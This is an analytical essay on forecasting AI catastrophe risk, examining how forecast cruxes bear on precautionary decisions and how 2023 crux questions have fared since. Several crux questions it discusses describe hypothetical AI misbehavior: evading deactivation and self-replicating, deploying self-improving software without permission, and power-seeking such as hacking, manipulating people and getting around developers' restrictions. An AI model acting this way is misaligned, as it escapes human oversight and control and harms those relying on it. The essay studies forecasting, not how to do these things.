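### A convergent crux that changes nobody's choice

FRI's strongest convergent crux was the evaluation question, about AI that can replicate itself and evade deactivation. Blake's risk estimate would rise from 0.20% to 0.22% after a yes and fall to 0.196% after a no. Yael's would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% or fall to 19.4%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 1%, Blake would reject it and Yael would take it whatever the answer, so the question has no decision value for either of them, even though Yael's VOI is about 1.4% of the maximum.

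An answer can change someone's decision only if the threshold lies between their forecast after a yes and their forecast after a no. Blake and Yael currently disagree about every precaution with a threshold between 0.20% and 22.9%. For thresholds from 0.22% to 19.4%, most of that range, the answer would change neither person's choice. Lowering the precaution's cost to 0.1 wouldn't help, because the threshold would then be 0.1% and both would already take the precaution.

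The question does have value for Yael at a higher threshold. Suppose the precaution costs 25, so it is worth taking only when the risk is above 25%. She would reject it today and expect to lose 22.9. If the answer were yes, she would pay 25 for the precaution rather than face an expected loss of 30.5, which saves her 5.5. She puts the chance of a yes at 31.5%, so the answer is worth about 1.7 to her. It is still worth nothing to Blake.

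All of this value comes from a yes answer, which would widen the gap between the two forecasts to about 30 points. Both forecasters would reject the expensive precaution today, but after a yes they would disagree about whether to take it.

Some participants in the study seem to have thought about the disagreement in terms of thresholds. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one skeptic who thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. For someone with that view, moving a forecast from 25% to 1% would remove nearly all of the numerical disagreement without changing what governments should do.

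### A divergent crux that settles the choice

A hypothetical crux is whether AI causes a blackout across several countries by 2030. Sam is skeptical of AI risk and Cora is concerned about it, but both give the blackout a 10% chance.

| | Sam | Cora | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.5% | 20% | 19.5 |
| After a yes | 3.2% | 47% | 43.8 |
| After a no | 0.2% | 17% | 16.8 |

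They agree about the chance of a blackout, so neither can expect the gap to shrink. Weighting 43.8 by 10% and 16.8 by 90% gives 19.5 again. The question is clearly divergent by FRI's log-score measure, with a VOD of −10.7% of the maximum, slightly worse than the most divergent question in the 2023 study.

The answer is still useful to Sam if the precaution costs 1. He rejects it today because he expects to lose only 0.5 without it. After a yes, he would pay 1 to avoid an expected loss of 3.2, which saves him 2.2. He gives a yes a 10% chance, so he should be willing to spend up to 0.22, or 22% of the precaution's cost, to learn the answer first, as long as the precaution would still work by then. The answer has no decision value for Cora, because she would take the precaution either way.

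Measured by VOI, Cora has more to gain. Her VOI is about 0.0091 in base-10 logs and Sam's is about 0.0019, mostly because her forecast is in a range where entropy is high. Sam scores higher on percent of maximum (POM), at 14% to Cora's 4%, but that is because his maximum is so low. POM doesn't account for how close he is to the threshold.

Real cruxes may rarely be as useful to skeptics as this one is to Sam. The study's red flag about escalating deaths from AI would move the median skeptic's risk estimate to 1.3%, which is enough to justify the precaution. But the median skeptic gives that red flag only a 0.2% chance of occurring, so its decision value for someone who shares that estimate is 0.2% × 0.3, or 0.0006.

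### When the forecasters still disagree

A policymaker who has to act on other people's forecasts could average them. For the precaution with a 1% threshold, averaging is enough to decide, even if Yael's and Blake's forecasts don't converge. The precaution is worth taking unless she gives Yael less than about 3.5% of the weight and Blake the rest. Neither answer to the evaluation question changes that figure by much.

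But she might have no good basis for choosing weights. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in his 1974 paper *On Indeterminate Probabilities* that a person in this position should keep a set of probabilities instead of combining them into one. An option is admissible if it is best according to at least one probability in the set. The table applies this rule to both pairs, again with a threshold of 1%.

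| Pair and answer | Range of forecasts | Admissible options |
|---|---|---|
| Blake and Yael, now | 0.20% to 22.9% | Both |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% to 30.5% | Both |
| Evaluators don't find them | 0.196% to 19.4% | Both |
| Sam and Cora, now | 0.5% to 20% | Both |
| The blackout happens | 3.2% to 47% | Precaution only |
| The blackout doesn't happen | 0.2% to 17% | Both |

The blackout would more than double the gap between Sam and Cora, and it is the only answer in the table that settles what to do.

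A narrower range of forecasts rules out an option only if the range no longer contains the threshold. Forecasts of 0.9% and 1.1% are close but leave both options admissible, while forecasts of 2% and 99% leave only the precaution. If the new range lies inside the old one, narrowing can remove options but can't add any. If the range also shifts, an option that was ruled out can become admissible. Forecasts of 2% and 20% both support the precaution, but if they fell to 0.5% and 10%, the gap would nearly halve and rejecting the precaution would become admissible.

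It also matters whose forecast changes. Blake and Yael would agree to reject the precaution if her forecast fell below 1%, which would close about 96% of the gap between them, but they would agree to take it if his rose above 1%, which would close less than 4%. Nearly all of the convergence that FRI calculated for this pair comes from Yael's forecast falling, and hers would have to move much further than Blake's before it affected this decision.

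With more than two options, the forecasts in between can matter as well. Levi thought the set should include them, as possible compromises. Suppose a half-measure costs 0.3 and averts 60% of the loss. It is the best option for anyone whose forecast is between 0.5% and 1.75%. Neither Blake nor Yael would choose it, but on Levi's view it is still admissible, because a forecast of 1% lies between theirs. For Sam and Cora, the blackout would rule out the half-measure too.

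When several options remain admissible, Levi allowed a further test, such as comparing their worst outcomes. The worst outcome is a loss of 1 with the full precaution and a loss of 100 without it, so this test would select the precaution even if Blake and Yael never agreed. But the rule is very cautious, because someone following it could take a precaution whenever a single forecast in the set is high enough to justify it, even if everyone else thinks the danger is negligible.

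### What agreement is good for

Many important decisions about AI need more than one person's consent. Suppose that Sam and Cora must both approve the precaution. Sam would block it today, and Cora expects heavy losses for her side if he does. The blackout question, which was worth nothing to her when she could act alone, now has value because a yes would persuade Sam. She gives a yes a 10% chance and expects it to save 46 (the loss of 47 it would avoid, minus 1 for the precaution), so the answer is worth 4.6 to her. The evaluation question would still be worth nothing to Blake and Yael, since neither answer would get Blake to agree.

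Joint decisions require agreement about what to do, which people can reach without agreeing on a probability. Moving their forecasts closer together is one way to reach it, and is more attractive when they also disagree about the threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. They may not know what the precaution would cost, how well it would work, or how to compare a slower economy with a small chance of extinction. Two sides choose differently when the threshold falls between their forecasts, so if it could be almost anything, bringing the forecasts closer makes this less likely.

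FRI's measure of disagreement, D, captures this quite well, as Frankel and Kamenica's result about thresholds shows. With the 1% threshold, Sam expects a loss of 0.5 from taking the precaution, while Cora expects a loss of 19 from rejecting it. These add up to 19.5, the gap between their forecasts in percentage points. If the threshold were outside the range between their forecasts, they would choose the same option, and neither would expect a loss from the other's choice. Adding up these losses over every threshold, with the weights that entropy uses, gives exactly D. VOD is therefore a reasonable guide to how much an answer would reduce the expected losses from disagreement, for someone with no particular precaution in mind.

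For a known threshold, the result can be the opposite. At 1%, the expected total for Sam and Cora falls about 22%, from 19.5 to 15.1, because a yes would reduce it to zero. For Blake and Yael, using FRI's pooled probability, the total falls less than 5%, from 22.7 to 21.7. The blackout question therefore reduces disagreement about this precaution much more, even though it is strongly divergent by VOD. At a threshold of 30%, it would increase expected disagreement, because Sam and Cora would both reject the precaution today but disagree about it after a yes.

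Finding out where people differ can also help researchers choose what to study, even if nobody's forecast moves. The disagreement over 15% economic growth, for instance, seemed to depend on whether AI useful enough to produce such growth would have to be controllable. Researchers can investigate that without waiting to see whether the growth happens.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) go further in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. They write that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, and they want forecasters to show whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. This distinction is useful because an experiment may settle a dispute about what AI can do, but it won't settle one about how much economic growth to give up for safety.

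People can also agree on a wrong answer. Both groups in the 2022 tournament roughly agreed about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad, and both were wrong. Suppose Sam and Cora both arrive at 0.5%, when someone who had examined all the evidence would say 3%. They would confidently reject a precaution worth three times its cost. If Cora had stayed at 20%, the precaution would at least not have been ruled out. Before acting on a new consensus, a policymaker should ask whether evidence produced it or people merely learned to predict one another.

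### Whether a crux inherits its importance

McCaslin and colleagues give a reason to look for informative questions before anyone has a specific decision in mind. They argue that if the ultimate question bears strongly on present policy, the events leading up to it must also matter for policy, in proportion to how strongly they are related to it and how likely people are to observe them.

This is a good reason to start with questions about catastrophe rather than chess. But a question's usefulness for a decision isn't proportional to the importance of its topic. Yael thinks there is nearly a one in three chance of the evaluators' finding, and her estimate would move by several points either way. If her threshold for acting is 1%, the answer still wouldn't help her decide, because her estimate would stay above the threshold whatever the evaluators found.

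Conditional forecasts also don't necessarily describe causes. A forecast that doesn't is often still good enough for deciding whether to take a precaution, just as a falling barometer is reason enough to carry an umbrella. But it is a poor guide to which events a government should try to bring about. For example, the concerned participants would be greatly reassured if leading alignment researchers became less worried, but talking those researchers out of their worries wouldn't make AI any safer.

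The answer to a crux may also change how well a precaution works. Sam's precaution was assumed to avert the whole loss whether or not the blackout happened. If a blackout meant that AI had become hard to shut down, the same precaution might avert only 30% of the loss. Sam would then expect it to save 0.96 if the answer was yes, slightly less than it costs. The answer would no longer be worth anything to him, even though its relationship to the probability of catastrophe had not changed.

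POM creates a different problem when people use it to choose questions for a decision. It can show what would change someone's mind, but it hides how little that person thinks is left to find out. The lowest forecast among the skeptics at the end of the 2023 study was 0.0001%. For that skeptic, knowing for certain whether a catastrophe was coming would be worth only about 0.0001, or one ten-thousandth of the precaution's cost. A question could have a POM of 50% for him and still not be worth his time.

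McCaslin and colleagues don't claim that VOI is enough to choose a policy. They describe a longer cycle in which researchers find informative questions, collect forecasts, and then ask experts and skilled forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and what those policies would cost. The later forecasts cover the policies' effects and costs, which determine the threshold and which VOI leaves out. But if researchers choose the cruxes first, they may discard a question like Sam's before anyone learns that it matters. It would probably be better to start with a few real policy choices and look for questions whose answers could move someone across the relevant threshold.

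### What decision-makers need from forecasts

*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some anecdotal support for starting with the choices. It criticizes forecasters for giving precise answers to questions decision-makers haven't asked. It reports that people building AI forecasting tools, including some in government, found that their users didn't know which issues to focus on and wanted help identifying the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. That makes the search for good questions worthwhile, but a question is right for these users only if it bears on something they might do.

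In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is a poor way to inform policymakers because it mixes randomness with ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have evidence for a star on only one of the six sides and evidence against it on only two, and the other three are unknown.

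Lohn recommends reporting these amounts separately. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, here 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome, here 4/6. Ignorance is the difference between the two. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N), where C is the evidence for catastrophe and N is the evidence against it. For the die, the same formula gives 1/3.

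The same gap between two probabilities can then reflect quite different disagreements. Lohn takes the initial medians from the 2023 study, 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group, and shows that both could rest on the same Belief:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

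On these invented numbers, the two camps would disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't think they actually believed this, since their arguments suggest that they also differed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

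The additional questions might reveal common ground, but they wouldn't necessarily make the decision easier. If a policymaker treats Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range of probabilities, the skeptics' range runs from 0.05% to about 50% and the concerned group's from 0.05% to almost 100%. Both ranges contain the 1% threshold, so the two camps would agree that both options are admissible, and the policymaker would be no closer to choosing one. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, especially when experts conflict.

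The method for combining experts' estimates can also determine the result. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, it is 4.2% by one standard rule and 3% by another. A policymaker who acts when Belief exceeds 10% would need to know which the experts meant. This supports Lohn's case for asking them, although people may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

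Sarma and colleagues put less weight on refining probability estimates. They point out that defense planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. Two people who accept the same forecast may also choose differently because they have different values, constraints or tolerance for risk. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist who agree on a probability may still weigh security against innovation differently.

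Planners still need probabilities, because they can't prepare equally for everything. But a 20% chance of some event doesn't show them whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance, so Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts conditional on the choices available. FRI's cruxes mostly condition on events instead. A policymaker deciding whether to mandate testing would want one forecast for a world where she does and another for a world where she doesn't, which isn't the same as a forecast given the news that testing has become law.

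Forecasts conditional on events are still useful for deciding when to reconsider a plan. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting observable triggers in advance, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would call for revising plans that assume slow progress. A trigger is most useful when people also agree in advance what they will do if it occurs. Sam and Cora could agree today to pay for the precaution if the blackout happens, without settling whether the risk would then be 3.2% or 47%.

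## What has happened to the questions since 2023

FRI expects to resolve most of the 2023 questions in 2030, but the event described in one of them has already happened. In the autumn of 2026, researchers used AI to solve two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most participants had said in advance that such an event would change their forecasts of catastrophe very little.

### What each camp said it would conclude

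The table gives the group medians that Rosenberg and colleagues published for nine of the questions. The last two columns show the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if the question resolves yes and if it resolves no.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of a yes, concerned | Chance of a yes, skeptics | Concerned after yes / no | Skeptics after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
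| AI reliably writes long programs without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI forecasts more accurately than a team of superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
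| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.00% / 0.02% |

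Each number is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person and needn't satisfy the averaging rule. Participants spent about an hour on the evaluation question and about ten minutes on each of the others.

### The mathematics question

The question resolves yes if an AI system is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the remaining Hilbert or Millennium Prize Problems. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Rosenberg and colleagues count an AI as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it, and they leave that judgment to a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy.

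The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI solved one Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

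Whether the Riemann proof meets the criterion is slightly debatable. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler setting and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict judge might question whether Claude supplied the key pieces or only one of them. But the panel would have to reject both solutions to answer no. The event has in substance happened, though the panel has not yet formally judged it.

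This was one of only four questions in the study on which the skeptics' median probability was higher than the concerned group's. The skeptics expected more of AI here, and their forecast was closer to what happened.

If anything, the concerned group forecast a slightly lower risk from AI conditional on such a breakthrough. Perhaps some thought that an AI this good at mathematics could help with alignment. At least half of the skeptics would not have changed their forecasts.

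### Events that come close to the criteria

FRI's coding question, which it took from Metaculus, is whether an AI can "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030. Length is no longer the difficulty. The Riemann proof is about 1,700 times as long as the question requires, and Kai Williams thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code humans have ever written. The proof checkers also rule out invalid steps, which is a stronger guarantee than most software has.

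One correct proof doesn't establish reliability, though, and a proof is an unusual kind of program because its writer can use a checker to find every mistake. For more ordinary programming, METR (formerly ARC Evals) measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. That is a low success rate for "reliably," and a program can pass a test and still contain bugs. Whether AI already meets the 2023 criterion depends mostly on how strictly the judge interprets "reliably."

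The forecasting question has a clearer threshold. An AI must be more accurate in 2030 than the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions, half of them with a long series of past data and half without. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that FRI announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Matching them would not meet the threshold, and a team's median is also hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation.

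The question about AI writing AI resolves yes only if an AI writes software that is better at writing AI software, does so without being asked, and deploys it without permission. An AI that greatly accelerated research at its developers' request would not count. Someone who thinks the main danger is AI speeding up its own development could therefore see that happen and still see the question resolve no.

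### Dangerous abilities and attempts to shut AI down

The evaluation question resolves yes only if METR or a project with similar aims concludes that leading models have all three abilities, based on their performance in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The project applies its own standards for what counts as "effective," and if several projects disagree, a panel decides. Evidence that models have only one of the abilities, or that they can complete longer software tasks like those in METR's time measurements, is not enough.

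These rules address some of the skeptics' complaints about vagueness, but they also make the result depend on the institutions doing the evaluation, which could decline to run a realistic test because it would be dangerous, or set a higher standard as models improve. A no in 2030 might mean that AI lacked the abilities or that nobody had demonstrated them to the required standard. The concerned group's median probability of a yes fell from 40% in the ten-minute version to 25% after an hour of reflection, while the skeptics' stayed at 1%.

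The shutdown question has the opposite problem, since its criteria are quite loose. For a yes, developers must try to disable or destroy an AI that cost them at least $10 million after it shows at least one listed kind of power-seeking behavior. They can do this voluntarily or because a regulator forces them to. The listed behaviors range from interfering with weapons to opening a bank account without being told to, and include hacking, manipulating people, and getting around developers' attempts to restrict the system.

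The question is worded with "after" rather than "because," so a developer who retired an old model to save money would literally satisfy it if the model had once opened a cryptocurrency wallet on its own. Participants presumably imagined something much more alarming. If the judges accept the literal reading, a yes would be weak evidence for anyone, regardless of the conditional forecasts in the table.

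A government order restricting who may use an AI system can also resemble a shutdown, but it doesn't disable or destroy the system. In June 2026, for example, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). To count, a shutdown must also follow one of the behaviors the question lists.

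### Mandatory testing

The same order does not count as a yes on the question of whether the US government will require testing before AI systems are deployed, because restricting access is not a testing requirement. It also did not count as a yes on a similar question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring FRI survey, because that question was about governments restricting an AI system's first public release on safety grounds, and Anthropic had already released the models.

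The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a release in this way by 2030. Those who expected it to take longer argued that companies' own restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its publication. Both arguments also apply to mandatory testing. Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold a Mythos model would not count as regulation, though other panelists took it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived.

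The 2023 wording doesn't specify which systems the rule must cover or how demanding the tests must be, so a narrow requirement for AI in one industry could arguably count as a yes. This ambiguity matters less than it would for a stronger crux, because neither camp's median forecast would change.

### Whether the participants' peers have changed their minds

The question about superforecasters cannot resolve until the people who took part in the 2022 tournament are surveyed again in 2030. The answer depends on whether their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 has reached 5% by then. Forecasts by other superforecasters are evidence about the likely result, but they can't settle the question.

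The question about alignment researchers is whether their probabilities have halved, but it gives no starting numbers. If a researcher never stated a probability in 2023, the answer will depend on what that person remembers believing. A no could also mean that the researchers became slightly less worried, stayed where they were, or became much more alarmed. The concerned group's median forecast if the answer is no, 32.4%, has to cover all of these cases.

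It would be more useful to ask each researcher for a dated probability now and another later, and to ask what had changed their mind. The reason matters because a breakthrough in alignment and a delay in AI progress might be equally reassuring but call for different policies.

### How well the 2022 forecasts have done

The earlier tournament has more resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year.

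Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
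| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Language models improved much faster than people expected, and this probably explains all four results, so they are far from independent tests. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts by roughly three to one. If they were independent, they would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Multiplying each column would then give the probability of all four results, and the experts' figure is about 65 times the superforecasters'.

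Experts were even more overoptimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, though. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant differences.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

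### Accuracy did not favor either side

FRI also checked whether people who had forecast more accurately in the short run gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate participants were split between people who were worried about AI and people who were not, so a policymaker who listened only to them would still hear both views. Finding out who forecasts best therefore does not settle the dispute. If most of the accurate forecasters had agreed, outsiders would have had some reason to adopt their view.

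The result doesn't prove that foresight about AI is useless for judging AI risk. There were only 38 questions, and the accuracy scores appear to have combined all the subjects. Someone could have scored well by correctly expecting little to change in nuclear weapons or disease, while being badly wrong about AI. Expecting little to change works well on most short-range questions, but one thing the two sides disagree about is whether it works for AI. The participants were also a fairly select group, which makes it harder to detect a relationship between skill and beliefs.

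Waiting until 2030 will help somewhat. One tournament question due that year is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so a yes would favor the experts by nine to one. A no would hardly distinguish the two groups, since they gave that outcome 99% and 91%.

The 2023 questions have a similar imbalance. Using the group medians, a yes on the evaluation question would favor the concerned group's forecasts by 25 to one, while a no would favor the skeptics' by only about 1.3 to one. The question on mandatory testing may be the best test of the two groups' foresight, whichever way it resolves. A yes would favor the concerned group by eight to one, and a no would favor the skeptics by 4.5 to one. But the answer would not change either group's median forecast for catastrophe.

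The answer to a question can show who forecasts well, and it can also be evidence about AI itself. The missing correlation is a problem for using answers to judge forecasters. Cruxes are meant to provide evidence about AI, so nobody has to defer to a better forecaster. A skeptic who said that a certain ability would raise their estimate to 1% should raise it when evaluators find that ability, even if the concerned camp has been wrong about everything else. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much anyone should trust a camp's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

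### Superforecasters have moved toward the experts on AI's impact

LEAP provides the best evidence on how forecasters' views have moved since 2025. Its members include more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute also surveys members of the public.

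In the summer of 2025, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. FRI repeated the question in April and May 2026. These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times:

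| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters moved further than the experts in the same direction. Individual changes varied much more than the averages suggest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest changed it by one level or less.

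Superforecasters on the panel no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, their median date for it is 2047, and the experts' is 2050. The superforecasters also expect AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

None of this shows that superforecasters have become more worried about catastrophe, because a technology could reach level 10 by curing most diseases or by killing everyone. About 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of the experts. The two groups can therefore come to agree about how powerful AI will be and still disagree about the risk, like the two camps in the 2023 study, which both expected powerful AI by 2100.

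In the May and June 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and experts gave 62%. Such an event could be far smaller than the catastrophes in the 2023 study.

Forecasters also seem to have underestimated AI progress several times. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Superforecasters on FRI's panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and then Alpöge announced the Riemann proof.

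Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so that forecast alone isn't evidence of poor judgment. But by the averaging rule, a forecaster can't expect future news to push their forecast in a particular direction, so someone who repeatedly revises upward may be revising too little each time. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because many of the surprises come from the same rapid trend.

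### Do people update as they said they would?

Testing this properly requires three forecasts from the same person: an initial probability of catastrophe, what that probability would become if a certain event happened, and a new probability soon after the event. The 2023 study collected the first two. The repeated LEAP question has an earlier and a later forecast, but it compares overall views of AI's impact and doesn't test anyone's earlier conditional forecast of catastrophe. FRI's 2025 assessment doesn't test these conditional forecasts either, because it scored predictions of events.

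FRI has collected conditional forecasts that could support a better test after 2030. In the May and June 2026 survey, the panel's experts gave these median probabilities that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow through 2030 | If AI progress is rapid through 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
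| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If 2030 resembles the rapid scenario and the same experts still put the risk by 2100 at 2%, they will not have changed their estimate as they predicted. They might have good reasons, such as new evidence about safety, but they would need to explain what had changed besides the speed of progress.

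Without these conditions, the panel's experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The tournament's AI experts had put the risk of the same kind of catastrophe at 0.35% and 5%. The two groups are made up of different people, and the tournament recruited some of its experts from those who study existential risk, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

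The Metaculus series that opened in August 2024, based on the interview project of McCaslin and colleagues, is another possible test. Once one of its four cruxes resolves, anyone can compare the earlier forecast of extinction conditional on that outcome with the forecast Metaculus users make afterward.

Even a close match there wouldn't show that individuals update as they predict. Different users might take part before and after the event, and other news could change the forecast at the same time. A mismatch would be ambiguous for the same reasons. Comparing forecasts from the day before and the day after would reduce the effect of other news, but many answers become predictable gradually, so part of the update would already have happened.

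The earlier studies contain hints that people's actual updates differ from the ones they say they would make. The concerned participants responded to policy news, although their group expected to learn nothing from mandatory testing, and two superforecasters in the interview project quadrupled their estimates. Neither case is a clean test, because nobody had asked these people beforehand about the events that changed their views.

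### Updating, standing firm and reinterpreting the evidence

Someone whose forecast doesn't change after a striking event may be refusing to accept the evidence, or may never have considered it relevant. Conditional forecasts recorded beforehand make it possible to tell which. Most of the 2023 skeptics said that a mathematical breakthrough would not change their forecasts. If they keep the same forecasts after the Riemann proof, they are doing what they said they would. They would be reinterpreting the evidence only if they had said a breakthrough would make them more worried and then found reasons why this one didn't count.

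People who had made no such forecast can more easily choose an interpretation afterward. Kai Williams describes two readings of the Riemann proof. One treats it as a warning. Yudkowsky said people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI," and he compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. The other is that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could excel at both and still struggle to plan a wedding.

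The concerned participants in the 2023 study did not treat such a breakthrough as a warning sign. They gave it a median chance of only 10%, and their median forecast was lower with a breakthrough than without one. "AI safety researchers predicted this" and "AI safety researchers said this would be alarming" are therefore separate claims. The result doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong or has changed position, since other people may well have named the problem in advance.

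de Neufville provides a clearer example of someone updating, though on AI's forecasting ability rather than on catastrophe. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. By August 2026 they were solving important open problems in mathematics, and he wrote that this reason no longer held and that AI forecasters were now close to the best humans. He had been working with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he had stated his reason publicly before the evidence removed it.

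Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to FRI's description of superforecasters as "bullish" about AI beating them. It argued that the full survey results were more nuanced. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters remaining useful, but its objection could be correct, and disputing a summary of a survey is different from explaining away a result after promising to accept it.

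The two camps' responses to the Riemann proof can't yet be classified this way, because the public reactions can't be matched with earlier conditional forecasts by the same people. The 22 participants in the 2023 study did record conditional forecasts. New forecasts from each of them, with short explanations, would show who had moved as predicted, who had moved for another reason, and who had decided that the breakthrough meant something different from what they expected in 2023.

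## Language models as finders of cruxes, 2026

Finding cruxes by interviewing experts is slow. McCaslin and colleagues spent about a year and a half on their 24 interviews and 75 questions. Judging the questions is also hard, because FRI's rankings rely on what people say they would conclude from an event. Nobody can check those predictions until the event happens or its deadline passes, usually in 2030 or later.

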